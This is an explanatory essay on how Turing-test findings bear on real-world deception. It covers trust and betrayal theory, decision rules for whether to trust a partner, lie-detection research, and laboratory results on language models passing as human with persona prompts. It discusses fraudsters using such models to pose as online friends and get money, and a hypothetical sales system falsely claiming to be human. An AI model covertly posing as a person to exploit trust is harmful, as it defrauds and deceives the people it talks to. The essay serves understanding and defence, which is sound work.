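# The Turing test when being fooled is costly: trust, betrayal and passing as human in practice

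## The imitation game, and what changes when trust is at risk

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it as the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and for most of its history philosophers argued over it as a test of whether machines can think. Some large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now pass it in chats of five or fifteen minutes. This raises the practical question of whether they could also pass as human in a romance, a business deal or a phone call that seems to come from a relative.

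In Turing's game, the judge knows that one player is a machine and loses nothing important by guessing wrong. When trust is at risk, a person may have no reason to suspect a machine, and may lose money, secrets or a friendship by mistaking one for a human. The danger ought to make people more careful, though the lack of warning ought to have the opposite effect.

### Turing's rules

Turing began with a parlour game for three human players. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator, or judge, sits in another. The judge knows them only as X and Y, questions them, and then decides which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can write the same. They all communicate by typewriter, ideally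 over a teleprinter line between the rooms, so that the judge can't identify the players by their voices.

A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often as before. His original test therefore compared two error rates and set no fixed percentage. He was less clear about whether the machine should now imitate a woman or simply a person. Jordan Boyd-Graber, in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosopher Susan Sterrett in separating the two readings. On one reading, a man and a computer each pretend to be a woman, and the experimenter compares how often each succeeds. On the other, which is what nearly everyone now means by the Turing test, the computer pretends to be human while the human answers naturally. Sterrett thinks the first is fairer because both contestants have to pretend. It also resembles fraud more closely,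 since the natural comparison for a machine posing as a lonely engineer is a human swindler posing as the same engineer.

The judge may not see, touch or hear the hidden parties, whom Turing called witnesses. The witnesses can boast as much as they like, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing wanted to separate intellectual from physical abilities, and saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. He chose not to examine the theory of the game, and assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man naturally would.

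Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore win at least 30 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that this 30 per cent figure belongs only to the prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark. The test itself can be run with a different percentage, time or number of exchanges.

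### Two parties or three

Researchers now run the test in two forms. In the three-party form, the judge questions a human and a machine side by side, knows there is one of each, and tries to pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine, so random guessing would give 50 per cent. In the two-party form, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

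Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why the three-party form should be harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. The judge also knows how many machines to expect, whereas a judge in a two-party test can end up calling everybody human, or nobody. A two-party score therefore means little on its own. If judges call 60 per cent of machines human, the result is impressive when they call the same share of real people human, but poor when they call 95 per cent of real people human.

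Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, a stricter standard than the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. They include ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges are not just guessing. In their view, a good two-party score shows only that people easily mistake the machine for a human, while a 50 per cent win rate in the three-party game shows that it is indistinguishable from one. That is fair if "indistinguishable" means indistinguishable to these judges, by text, in conversations of this length.

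### Trust, reliance and betrayal

A judge who mistakes the machine for a human may not have trusted anyone. Shah and Warwick (2019), in *Trust and Decision Making in Turing's Imitation Game*, describe such verdicts as misplaced trust. They report that more than 30 per cent of an audience that analysed a conversation from a Turing test at Bletchley Park made the same identification errors as the judge. But this finding concerns belief, since neither the judge nor the audience had entrusted anything to the machine.

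The kind of trust a fraudster exploits means making oneself vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will not take advantage. The stakes are what the person could lose, and wrongly rejecting a real human can also lead to a loss. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another's "possible but not expected ill will". She contrasted it with reliance, using the story of Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on his good will. Trust depends on good will, so it can be "betrayed, or at least let down".

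Baier went on to treat trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with something they value and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. That discretion creates the danger, because a surgeon or a plumber who acts against a client's interests can pass the damage off as an honest mistake, keep the client's trust and do more harm later. Baier called this a vulnerability to "disguised ill will", and remarked that trust is always an invitation to confidence tricksters.

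Many later writers went further and treated vulnerability to betrayal as what distinguishes trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust lists vulnerability to betrayal "in particular" among trust's requirements. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that Baier's phrase allows for people who are let down without being betrayed, such as the climber whose partner drops the rope. A journal editor is let down when an author misses a deadline, but may feel betrayed if the author sends the promised paper to a rival journal. On this account, betrayal requires a relationship that rests partly on loyalty, such as a friendship or romance, so a five-minute chat in an experiment doesn't qualify.

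A workable definition of betrayal in dealings with machines is exploiting trust that one has knowingly invited. This definition stays close to Baier (1994), *The possibility of sustaining trust*, where the grave wrong is to betray trust "which one has encouraged". It also separates betrayal from a mere failure to perform, such as a chatbot giving bad directions.

### Who betrays when a machine passes as a friend?

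A machine that fools someone by passing as human has probably not betrayed them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that an AI system can disappoint us, as a broken elevator can, but cannot betray us, because it has no feelings towards us and nobody can hold it responsible. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about robots because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, took a more guarded position. She held that we can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". Her examples of artificial agents were firms and government bodies, and whether some future AI system might also count as one is a separate question.

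Ordinary people seem to agree with Ryan, at least when they know they are dealing with an AI. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered a story in which an AI reveals after many years that it has used a user's information to improve itself and raise profits. Just over half had mixed feelings. None called the AI disloyal; they talked about consent, and some thought the user should have known better. But the user in the story knew all along that the partner was an AI, whereas someone who believed they were confiding in a human friend would not have had the same chance to know better.

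In the covert case, the victim really trusts a friend who does not exist. The natural candidate for betrayer is whoever set up the machine to invite that trust. Ryan likewise attributes the breach to a system's developers or users, and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) proposes treating trust in AI as trust in relationships that pass through the system to the people behind it. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) describes a three-party structure in companion apps: the user, the AI and a provider that can rewrite the AI's behaviour from outside the conversation. The conversation draws commitment from the user, but no agent inside it bears the obligations that would normally follow. Lange is writing about openly labelled products, whose users at least know that a company exists, whereas the target of a covert machine does not know there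 is a third party.

On the loyalty account, it is hard to say what loyalty the operator broke, since the operator was never the victim's friend. But a human swindler who pretends to be a friend in person never meant to be loyal either, and few people would hesitate to call that a betrayal. The swindler led someone to count on loyalty and then exploited it, and an operator who works through a machine does the same. The case is less clear when a firm sets a system to sell subscriptions and the system, without instruction, claims to be a lonely human. Nobody knowingly invited that trust. Ryan would still hold the firm responsible for not preventing the deception, which seems right, but the wrong looks more like negligence than betrayal, even though the customer loses the same money.

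The harm can also come before any request. If the victim confides secrets, the operator has them as soon as the victim types them.

### An online friend beside the imitation game

In a hypothetical case, a woman in an online gardening group gets a message from a stranger. They write to each other every day for two months. Then the stranger mentions a hospital bill and asks her for $2,000. The stranger is a language model run by a fraudster.

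| | Imitation game | Online friend | Effect on the deceiver's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge knows that one of two witnesses is a machine | None, and only one partner to look at | Easier |
| Operator's aim | To pass as human | To get the money | Easier |
| Other checks | Text only | Video call, meeting, a relative's opinion | Harder, if she uses them |
| Length | Five minutes | Two months | Uncertain |
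| What counts | A verdict | A payment or a refusal | Uncertain |
| Cost of error | Little or none | Her savings, or a real friend | Uncertain |

The difference between the Turing test and ordinary deception that writers on the test stress most is that its judges are warned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fooling "ordinary observers" in other circumstances is not enough; the program has to survive questions from someone who knows that a machine is there. Boyd-Graber therefore refuses to count Google Duplex, which phoned restaurants to book tables and occasionally said "um", or Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, because the people they dealt with did not know that they were judges. This is correct as a ruling about Turing's test, but anyone worried about fraud is interested in the target who has not been warned. Such a target might ask a new friend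 about roses, but would have no reason to ask about his training data. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to make the model drop its instructions, which hardly anyone does with a new friend.

A fraudster's aim also makes deception easier. Passing as human is the goal of the imitation game, but a fraudster uses it to get a payment, a password or a vote. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen gives the example of bots that persuade people to share their social security numbers. An operator with that aim can drop anyone who grows suspicious and bring in a human accomplice for a phone call. A machine that judges identify nine times out of ten fails every version of the test, but at the same rate, a hundred out of a thousand strangers would still believe it was human.

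The woman, however, can make checks that Turing's judge is not allowed to make. She can ask for a video call, propose a meeting or show the messages to her sister. These checks do not rest on the conversation, so fluent writing alone cannot satisfy them. They protect her only if she thinks to make them, and without a warning she may not. It is also awkward to ask a friend to prove they exist.

Two months give a machine many more chances to contradict itself than five minutes do. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or several hours might be more exacting, and would be more informative about long-running manipulation. But more time also helps the deceiver. In Baier's account, trust often grows slowly and imperceptibly, and is much easier to maintain than to start. She also thought that lasting trust needs some tact and readiness to forgive, which here means overlooking an occasional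 odd reply.

A payment is a different kind of evidence from a verdict. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* distinguishes the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour: a climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner he does not trust. The woman might pay while half suspecting a trick, because the hospital story could be true. Or she might never doubt that her friend is human and refuse anyway, because she does not lend money. How often a machine passes as human and how often it gets paid therefore have to be measured separately.

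In the three-party game, a judge who gets it wrong mistakes the machine for the human and the human for the machine, but neither mistake does much harm. The woman can make only one of these mistakes at a time, and she either loses $2,000 by trusting wrongly or abandons a sick friend by refusing wrongly. The risk of losing money should make her more suspicious, and the risk of abandoning a friend should make her less so. For most of the two months she has no reason to think about either, because nobody has asked her for anything. The laboratory results also don't settle whether people judge more accurately when they have something to lose. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments try giving judges incentives.

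## How costs and base rates change the decision to trust

The woman with the gardening friend has to judge how likely he is to be a machine and decide how much doubt is enough to refuse him. Signal detection theory separates these two problems. A radar operator who reports every flicker on the screen will catch more bombers than a colleague who reports fewer, without being any better at telling bombers from birds. In the same way, people with something to lose may call more partners machines without getting any better at telling machines from people.

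### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a judge scores each partner on how machine-like the conversation seems. Machines score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some people write stiffly and some machines write well. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average machine score and the average human score, measured in standard deviations. This usually assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide. If a judge meets equal numbers of humans and machines, and labels as machines those who score above the midpoint between the two averages, the judge is right about 60 per cent of the time at d′ = 0.5 and about 84 per cent at d′ = 2.

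The threshold is the score above which the judge treats a partner as a machine. Trusting a machine is a false acceptance, and turning away a real person is a false rejection. Lowering the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and only better sensitivity reduces both.

Researchers can work out d′ from two rates:

d′ = z(share of machines rejected) − z(share of humans rejected)

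Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. In the two-party test where judges call 60 per cent of machines human, d′ is 0 if they also call 60 per cent of real people human, and about 1.4 if they call 95 per cent of real people human.

### The rule for rejecting a partner

Let p be the probability that a partner is a machine, given everything the person has seen so far. Trusting the partner has an expected cost of p times the cost of being fooled. Rejecting the partner has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of turning away a real human. Rejection is therefore cheaper when:

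p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of rejecting a human ÷ cost of being fooled

The left-hand side is the odds that the partner is a machine. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the odds before the conversation, which come from the base rate, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this conversation would be from a machine than from a human. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule:

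Reject when the likelihood ratio for "machine" > (odds of human) × (cost of rejecting a human ÷ cost of being fooled)

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller version of this rule, with a separate payoff for each of the four possible outcomes. It reduces to the same rule if each cost is the difference in payoff between getting that case right and getting it wrong.

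The threshold for refusing depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Making both ten times larger leaves it unchanged, so high stakes do not by themselves call for more suspicion. If the gardening friend asks for $2,000 and abandoning a real friend would be as bad for the woman as losing $200, she should refuse when the chance that he is a machine is above about 9 per cent. If abandoning a real friend would be as bad as losing $2,000, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

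### A worked example

Suppose that one contact in 100 is a machine, that every machine is fraudulent, and that being fooled costs $10,000 while rejecting a real person costs $100. The odds of human are 99 to 1 and the cost ratio is 1 to 100, so the rule is to reject when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.99. A conversation that gives no information either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is enough to justify rejection even though the partner is still 99 per cent likely to be human.

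| Policy | Real people rejected | Machines trusted | Average cost per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 0% | 100% | $100 |
| Reject everyone | 100% | 0% | $99 |
| Judge by conversation, d′ = 0.5 | 41% | 39% | $80 |
| Judge by conversation, d′ = 2 | 16% | 16% | $32 |
| Reliable $5 outside check on everyone | 0% | 0% | $5 |

A judge with a d′ of 0.5 cannot get the cost below $80, and even that requires turning away about 67 real people for every machine stopped, which hardly anyone could do in their social life. The outside check does better mainly because it is accurate, and it would still beat this judge at $50. A judge would need a d′ of about 3.9 to match the $5 check by conversation alone.

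At d′ = 0, no threshold helps. Every conversation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge does no better than rejecting at random, and the average cost is between $99 and $100 whatever share they reject. Against a perfect imitation, a judge can only trade one kind of mistake for the other. The remaining options are a blanket policy of trusting or rejecting everyone, or a check outside the conversation.

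The base rate matters as much as the costs. If only one contact in 1,000 is a machine, the likelihood ratio has to reach about 10 before rejection makes sense. At d′ = 0.5, almost no conversation provides evidence that strong, so without a check the best policy is to trust practically everyone, which costs about $10 per contact. Checking everyone costs $5 per contact, half as much. Once machines are rarer than one in 2,000, checking everyone costs more than it saves, and it is better to check only contacts who ask for something.

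People seldom know the base rate, and they may misuse it when they do. Lynn and colleagues review research that found people give too much weight to small stated probabilities. They also report that people in detection experiments do not easily adjust their thresholds to the payoffs. The rule is therefore a standard for judging decisions but a poor description of how people make them.

### Why a three-party test hides the threshold

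In the three-party game, one of the two witnesses is always a machine, so the base rate is fixed at one in two. The judge only has to decide which witness seems more machine-like. A very suspicious judge is suspicious of both witnesses, so the extra suspicion cancels out. The game is therefore a good measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't measure how much evidence the same judge would want before accusing a friend.

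The d′ for a given win rate is the z value of the share of games in which the judge was right, multiplied by √2 because the judge is comparing two uncertain scores instead of one. Jones and Bergen recorded a 73 per cent win rate for one model, so the judges were right 27 per cent of the time. The z value of 27 per cent is −0.61, which gives a d′ of about −0.87. A win rate of 50 per cent gives a d′ of 0, and the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast gives about 0.74. The weak judge in the worked example, with a d′ of 0.5, would lose to the machine in about 36 per cent of three-party games.

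The minus sign means that the judges did worse than chance. Judges with no information would have been right half the time. These judges were right 27 per cent of the time, so they had noticed some difference between the witnesses and misinterpreted it. Reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73 per cent of games. A target who relied on the same impressions would do worse than one who tossed a coin. But the result doesn't show that the machine was indistinguishable from the humans, because something in the conversations did separate them.

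### Missing clues and misread clues

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, base their account of the Turing test on this distinction. They call it a failure of encoding when a judge fails because nothing in the machine's text distinguishes it from human writing, and a failure of readout when the clues are there but the judge misses or misuses them. An ordinary Turing test can give the same score in both cases.

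People and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, answered questions about the characters in short stories from a psychological test. The stories were about deception, irony and misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that judges could not look for mistakes in reasoning. More than 3,800 people each read one story with one human and one machine answer. Some had to pick out the machine's answer and others the human's.

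The texts contained enough clues for a simple statistical model to identify the source with 98 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5, using twelve features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. People did much worse. Their d′ against GPT-4 was 1.36 when they looked for the machine and 1.10 when they looked for the human. Against GPT-5 it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. Zhao and colleagues did not correct these values for the choice between two texts. Dividing by √2 makes that correction and lowers the GPT-5 values to roughly 0.54 and 0.19, so the weak judge in the worked example is about as good as these people at spotting GPT-5.

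People erred partly because they still treated longer answers as machine-written, which worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users made better use of punctuation and typing errors when they looked for the machine. GPT-5 judged better still, with an uncorrected d′ of about 2 in both tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the judges' explanations with the features that predicted their choices, a step they call meta-readout. People's explanations matched their choices better than GPT-5's did. GPT-5 often named features it had used but got their direction wrong. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of a machine when it had treated detail as a sign of a human. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a new friend is real might therefore get a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, and would have trouble checking the verdict.

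The models in this experiment were not told to pass as human, and the judges could not ask questions. Outside the experiment, a fraudster can remove a clue by telling a model to make typing errors, and a target can gain one by asking a question the model handles badly. Paying closer attention can only help the target use clues already in the text, whereas another question or an outside check can bring in new information.

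### What higher stakes change

The best threshold for trust depends on the costs of errors, so it changes when the stakes change. Sensitivity improves only if people probe harder or better. Experiments on other kinds of judgment show that the threshold can easily shift without a change in sensitivity. In a visual search task described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who got bad feedback raised more false alarms than the control group, but their sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly.

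Being let down has a similar effect. In *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape* (Son and Yoo, 2026), players of a computer game watched an opponent chase prey and decided whether to speed the opponent up or slow it down. Sometimes an opponent that had seemed helpful turned competitive after the decision. After this happened, players were less willing to speed up the next opponent than its behaviour warranted. Unexpected help did not similarly bias them towards trust. The suspicion disappeared as soon as the betrayals stopped, but this may not hold for betrayal by a friend, since these players had lost only a little prize money.

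Research on human lies provides much more evidence about sensitivity. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, giving a d′ of about 0.2. If people spotted machines no better than this, judging by conversation in the worked example would cost about $92 per contact, hardly less than rejecting everyone.

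Some researchers think these figures underestimate people's ability to detect lies, because participants in most laboratory studies tell trivial lies and lose nothing if they are caught. According to the leakage hypothesis, liars with a lot at stake feel fear or guilt, which shows in their face and voice. *High stakes lies* (2015) fits this view. In that study, 107 observers judged 36 video clips of honest and dishonest speakers who had a great deal to lose in real life. Police officers were right 72 per cent of the time and other observers 68 per cent.

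The wider evidence goes against it. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples to see how well statistical methods could predict lying from several behavioural cues. Accuracy was nearly 70 per cent and stable across settings, including those with strong emotion or motivation. Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive whether or not they are lying. They attribute this to a stereotype of liars as anxious and tormented, which an honest person with a lot to lose can also fit. Higher stakes for the speaker then lead to more accusations without more accuracy. The results in *High stakes lies* may hold for those videos, but 36 clips are a small sample of speakers, and some speakers are much easier to read than others.

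The gap between 70 per cent for statistical methods and 54 per cent for people resembles the gap that Zhao and colleagues found between clues and readout. Closing it would have a limited benefit, because a judge of machines who was right 70 per cent of the time would still lose about $60 per contact in the worked example.

Even if the leakage hypothesis is right about humans, it is little help in detecting a machine in a text chat. The machine has no face or voice to give it away, and there is no reason to expect it to get flustered when more money is at stake. Hartwig and Bond describe an early experiment in which highly motivated liars were harder to catch than other liars when judges had only their words.

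While the dispute about leakage concerns what the liar stands to lose, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) focus on the judge's stakes in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* They argue that people register lies unconsciously and become aware of them when the cost of being deceived exceeds the social cost of showing distrust. These two costs closely match those in the rejection rule, but the theory adds that high stakes should improve accuracy as well as shift the threshold. Some of the evidence they review is consistent with this, since reminders of death improved lie detection, especially among very trusting people. Other findings fit less well. Judges whom experimenters promised a reward did worse than those with nothing to gain, and police officers tend to see lies everywhere.

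Whether people can detect lies unconsciously is also in doubt. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* points to failed replications and argues that people are unconsciously inclined to believe others. On present evidence, it would be unwise to count on this ability emerging when money is at risk.

### When the question never comes up

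Everyone in these experiments knew that they were supposed to judge. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that knowing this changes the result. According to his truth-default theory, people passively believe what others tell them and do not consider the possibility of deception until something triggers the thought. Without a trigger, their accuracy at detecting lies as they hear them is close to zero.

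His favourite example is also a close human parallel to a machine posing as a person. Psychologists often plant research assistants who pretend to be fellow participants, and real participants almost never suspect them. The assistants can lie about who they are without acting brilliantly because nobody is looking for the deception.

In signal detection terms, a person in this state is not comparing the evidence with any threshold, even a high one. Raising the stakes should lower the threshold of someone who is already wondering whether she is being fooled, but it does nothing for someone who isn't. A request for $2,000 may start her wondering, but by then the friendship is two months old and she may already have given away her secrets.

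Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival explanation: people lean towards belief because they know that most communication is honest. Without good clues, they make an educated guess from the base rate. If so, telling people that machines are common on a dating site should make them more suspicious of every match there. If Levine is right, this information will help only those who think of it during a conversation. The two explanations are hard to separate in the laboratory because asking people whether they believe someone prompts them to consider deception.

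A study that ten Brinke and colleagues describe has the same difficulty. During a group task, nobody suspected that one member was a traitor. After the group had broken up and the participants learned that there had been a traitor, up to 66 per cent identified the right person. Ten Brinke and colleagues infer that people could use what they had noticed once suspicion no longer threatened the group. But telling the participants about the traitor also warned them, and Levine would expect that warning to make the difference.

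A general warning on its own mostly makes people readier to call something a lie, without making them better overall at telling lies from truths. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Stel and van Dijk found that inducing distrust made people less accurate at judging both, though Levine doubts that result because the effect is implausibly large and conflicts with hundreds of others. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports a similar pattern for personality, in that trusting people believe more of what they hear but are neither better nor worse at detecting lies.

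Levine first saw this readiness to believe as lazy thinking, but later as useful, because most people are honest most of the time. He thinks people do best when they are suspicious in the right situations and judge what someone says in context, checking facts and asking about motives. A request for money, for example, can be strong evidence that an online friend is a machine. Suppose every fraudulent machine eventually asks for money, and one real online friend in 100 does. The request then has a likelihood ratio of 100, and it raises the probability that a partner is a fraudulent machine from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, however human the messages sound.

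### Trust as a decision to stop checking

Checking takes time, even for someone who remembers to do it. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that a person who trusts a partner no longer checks everything the partner does. They test whether this habit can persist in a mathematical model where players meet repeatedly and may cooperate or cheat in each round. Finding out what a partner did lowers a player's payoff.

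A trusting player starts by checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by a set margin (three in most of the simulations), the player cooperates every round and usually has a one-in-four chance of checking. If a check reveals cheating, the player goes back to checking every round for good. Perret and colleagues also include an exploiter who cooperates until the trusting player stops checking every round, and then always cheats.

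In the model, trust survived across a wide range of games, even with exploiters present. It raised cooperation most when cheating was tempting, because players who checked every round wasted too much on checking. It also helped when players sometimes cheated by accident, because trusting players overlooked many slips that would otherwise have started feuds. This is close to Baier's point that lasting trust needs some readiness to forgive.

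The gardening friend uses the same strategy as the exploiter. In the model, an exploiter gets away with about four rounds of cheating before being caught if its partner checks one round in four. If the partner checks only one round in 25, the exploiter gets away with about 21 rounds in a 50-round game. A language model makes this strategy easier to carry out, because it can write two months of friendly messages in far less time than a human swindler.

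However, every round in the model has the same stakes, which makes trust look safer than it is in a friendship with a fraudster. In such a friendship, one round can be worth more than all the others combined, and the fraudster chooses when it comes. Checking whenever the stakes jump is a good defence against this, and much better than checking messages at random. The woman has little reason to spend $5 on verifying a message about roses, but when her friend asks for $2,000, a reliable $5 check is worth making if the chance of fraud is greater than one in 400.

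## Laboratory Turing tests with nothing at stake

Laboratory Turing tests are still the most direct evidence of how well people can tell a language model from a person when they are trying to, even though the judges lose nothing if they are wrong. In three-party games, judges have picked the machine as the human in 3 to 76 per cent of games, depending on the model, its instructions and the judges.

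### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. They released the results in 2025 and published a longer version in May 2026. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge wrote to both witnesses on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and had five minutes in total for the two conversations. The judge then picked the human, gave a confidence rating and explained the choice. Nobody found out after a round whether they had been right. A typical game contained eight messages, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

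Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also supplied the rules, some recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as what the study paid. In the persona prompt, they added a character to play, a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so its scores are close to the best they knew how to get. A fraudster would also try several prompts and keep the one that worked.

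The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o, along with Meta's open model Llama 3.1. It also included ELIZA to check whether judges were just guessing.

| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
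| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges weren't guessing at random, or ELIZA would have won half its games. Many of those it fooled had reasoned that no AI would be so sarcastic or rude. More surprisingly, with the plain prompt neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA. But GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the real humans by a wide margin in both groups.

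Llama's pass among the students is much weaker evidence. It won 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 36 to 55 per cent. Passing requires only a win rate not significantly below 50 per cent, which is easier to achieve in a small sample.

Because five minutes is short, a third study had 205 Prolific participants play 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. The typical conversation now had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant.

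The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little. Llama is the only language model that played both lengths, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent. With about 150 games in each condition, that drop could be due to chance. GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but the cause could be either the longer games or the change of model.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can beat real people at seeming human because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave, and a well-chosen persona can fit that idea better than a randomly chosen person does. Nobody had coached the human witnesses, who might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

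### What judges asked, and what helped

Turing imagined a judge who would ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning only 12 per cent of the time. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19 per cent they asked whether the witness was human.

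Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Language models learn from a lot of writing about experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily produce convincing answers. Judges were most accurate when they sent nonsense messages or orders to ignore instructions, but few did. Jones and Bergen don't know whether these tactics worked or whether better judges happened to think of them. Assigning tactics to judges at random could settle this.

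When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly cited writing style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation. Some could only say that a witness felt right. Judges were more often correct when they cited how a witness handled questions or something the witness did not know. A model has to leave most of its knowledge out of its answers to pass as a person, and a gap in a witness's knowledge was fairly good evidence of a human.

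The students were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but that can't be the whole reason, because they were also more accurate with every kind of question except one. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from sharing a campus with the human witness, which let them ask about local slang or places to have lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69 per cent of games. A caller pretending to be a relative could be asked about far more shared history, but these experiments don't show how much that would protect the person being called.

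Neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often reliably helped participants tell people from machines. No trait that Jones and Bergen measured predicted accuracy in both groups of the five-minute study, students and Prolific participants, and none predicted it in the 15-minute study. Students who thought they had judged well generally had, but the Prolific participants' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

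This may be because ordinary chatbots are polite and openly AI, so using them is poor practice for spotting one that is posing as a human. Frequent chatbot users did make better use of some clues in the story experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where the models had no instructions to pass as human. A persona prompt removes many of the habits these users would have learned to recognise. Jones and Bergen's judges also had no feedback to help them learn new clues.

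### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, reached the opposite conclusion about another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo. They tried to follow Turing's text more closely than earlier researchers had. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, questioned both witnesses for as long as they liked, and then stuck a note reading "human" or "computer" on each machine. The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines. Of 37 judges, 36 identified the model correctly, so its win rate was about 3 per cent.

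They also ran the parlour game on which Turing based his test, in which a man poses as a woman. Judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games, so the men won 57 per cent. This is the score a machine has to match under Turing's original comparison of error rates. GPT-5 and Llama scored 59 and 56 per cent in the 15-minute games, about as well as the men, although the judges and the pretence were different.

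Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits made earlier tests too easy for the machine. Their judges spent 14 minutes on average when one witness was a computer, and only four of all 74 games ended within five minutes. But in their own data, the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. In a later study, Jones and Bergen gave judges 15 minutes, and the models still passed.

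The prompt is a more likely explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university and "answer in formal language" in no more than two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors, which is a strange way for a student to chat. It also instructed the model to pause before answering, which a program that only produces text cannot do on its own. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each reply according to its length.

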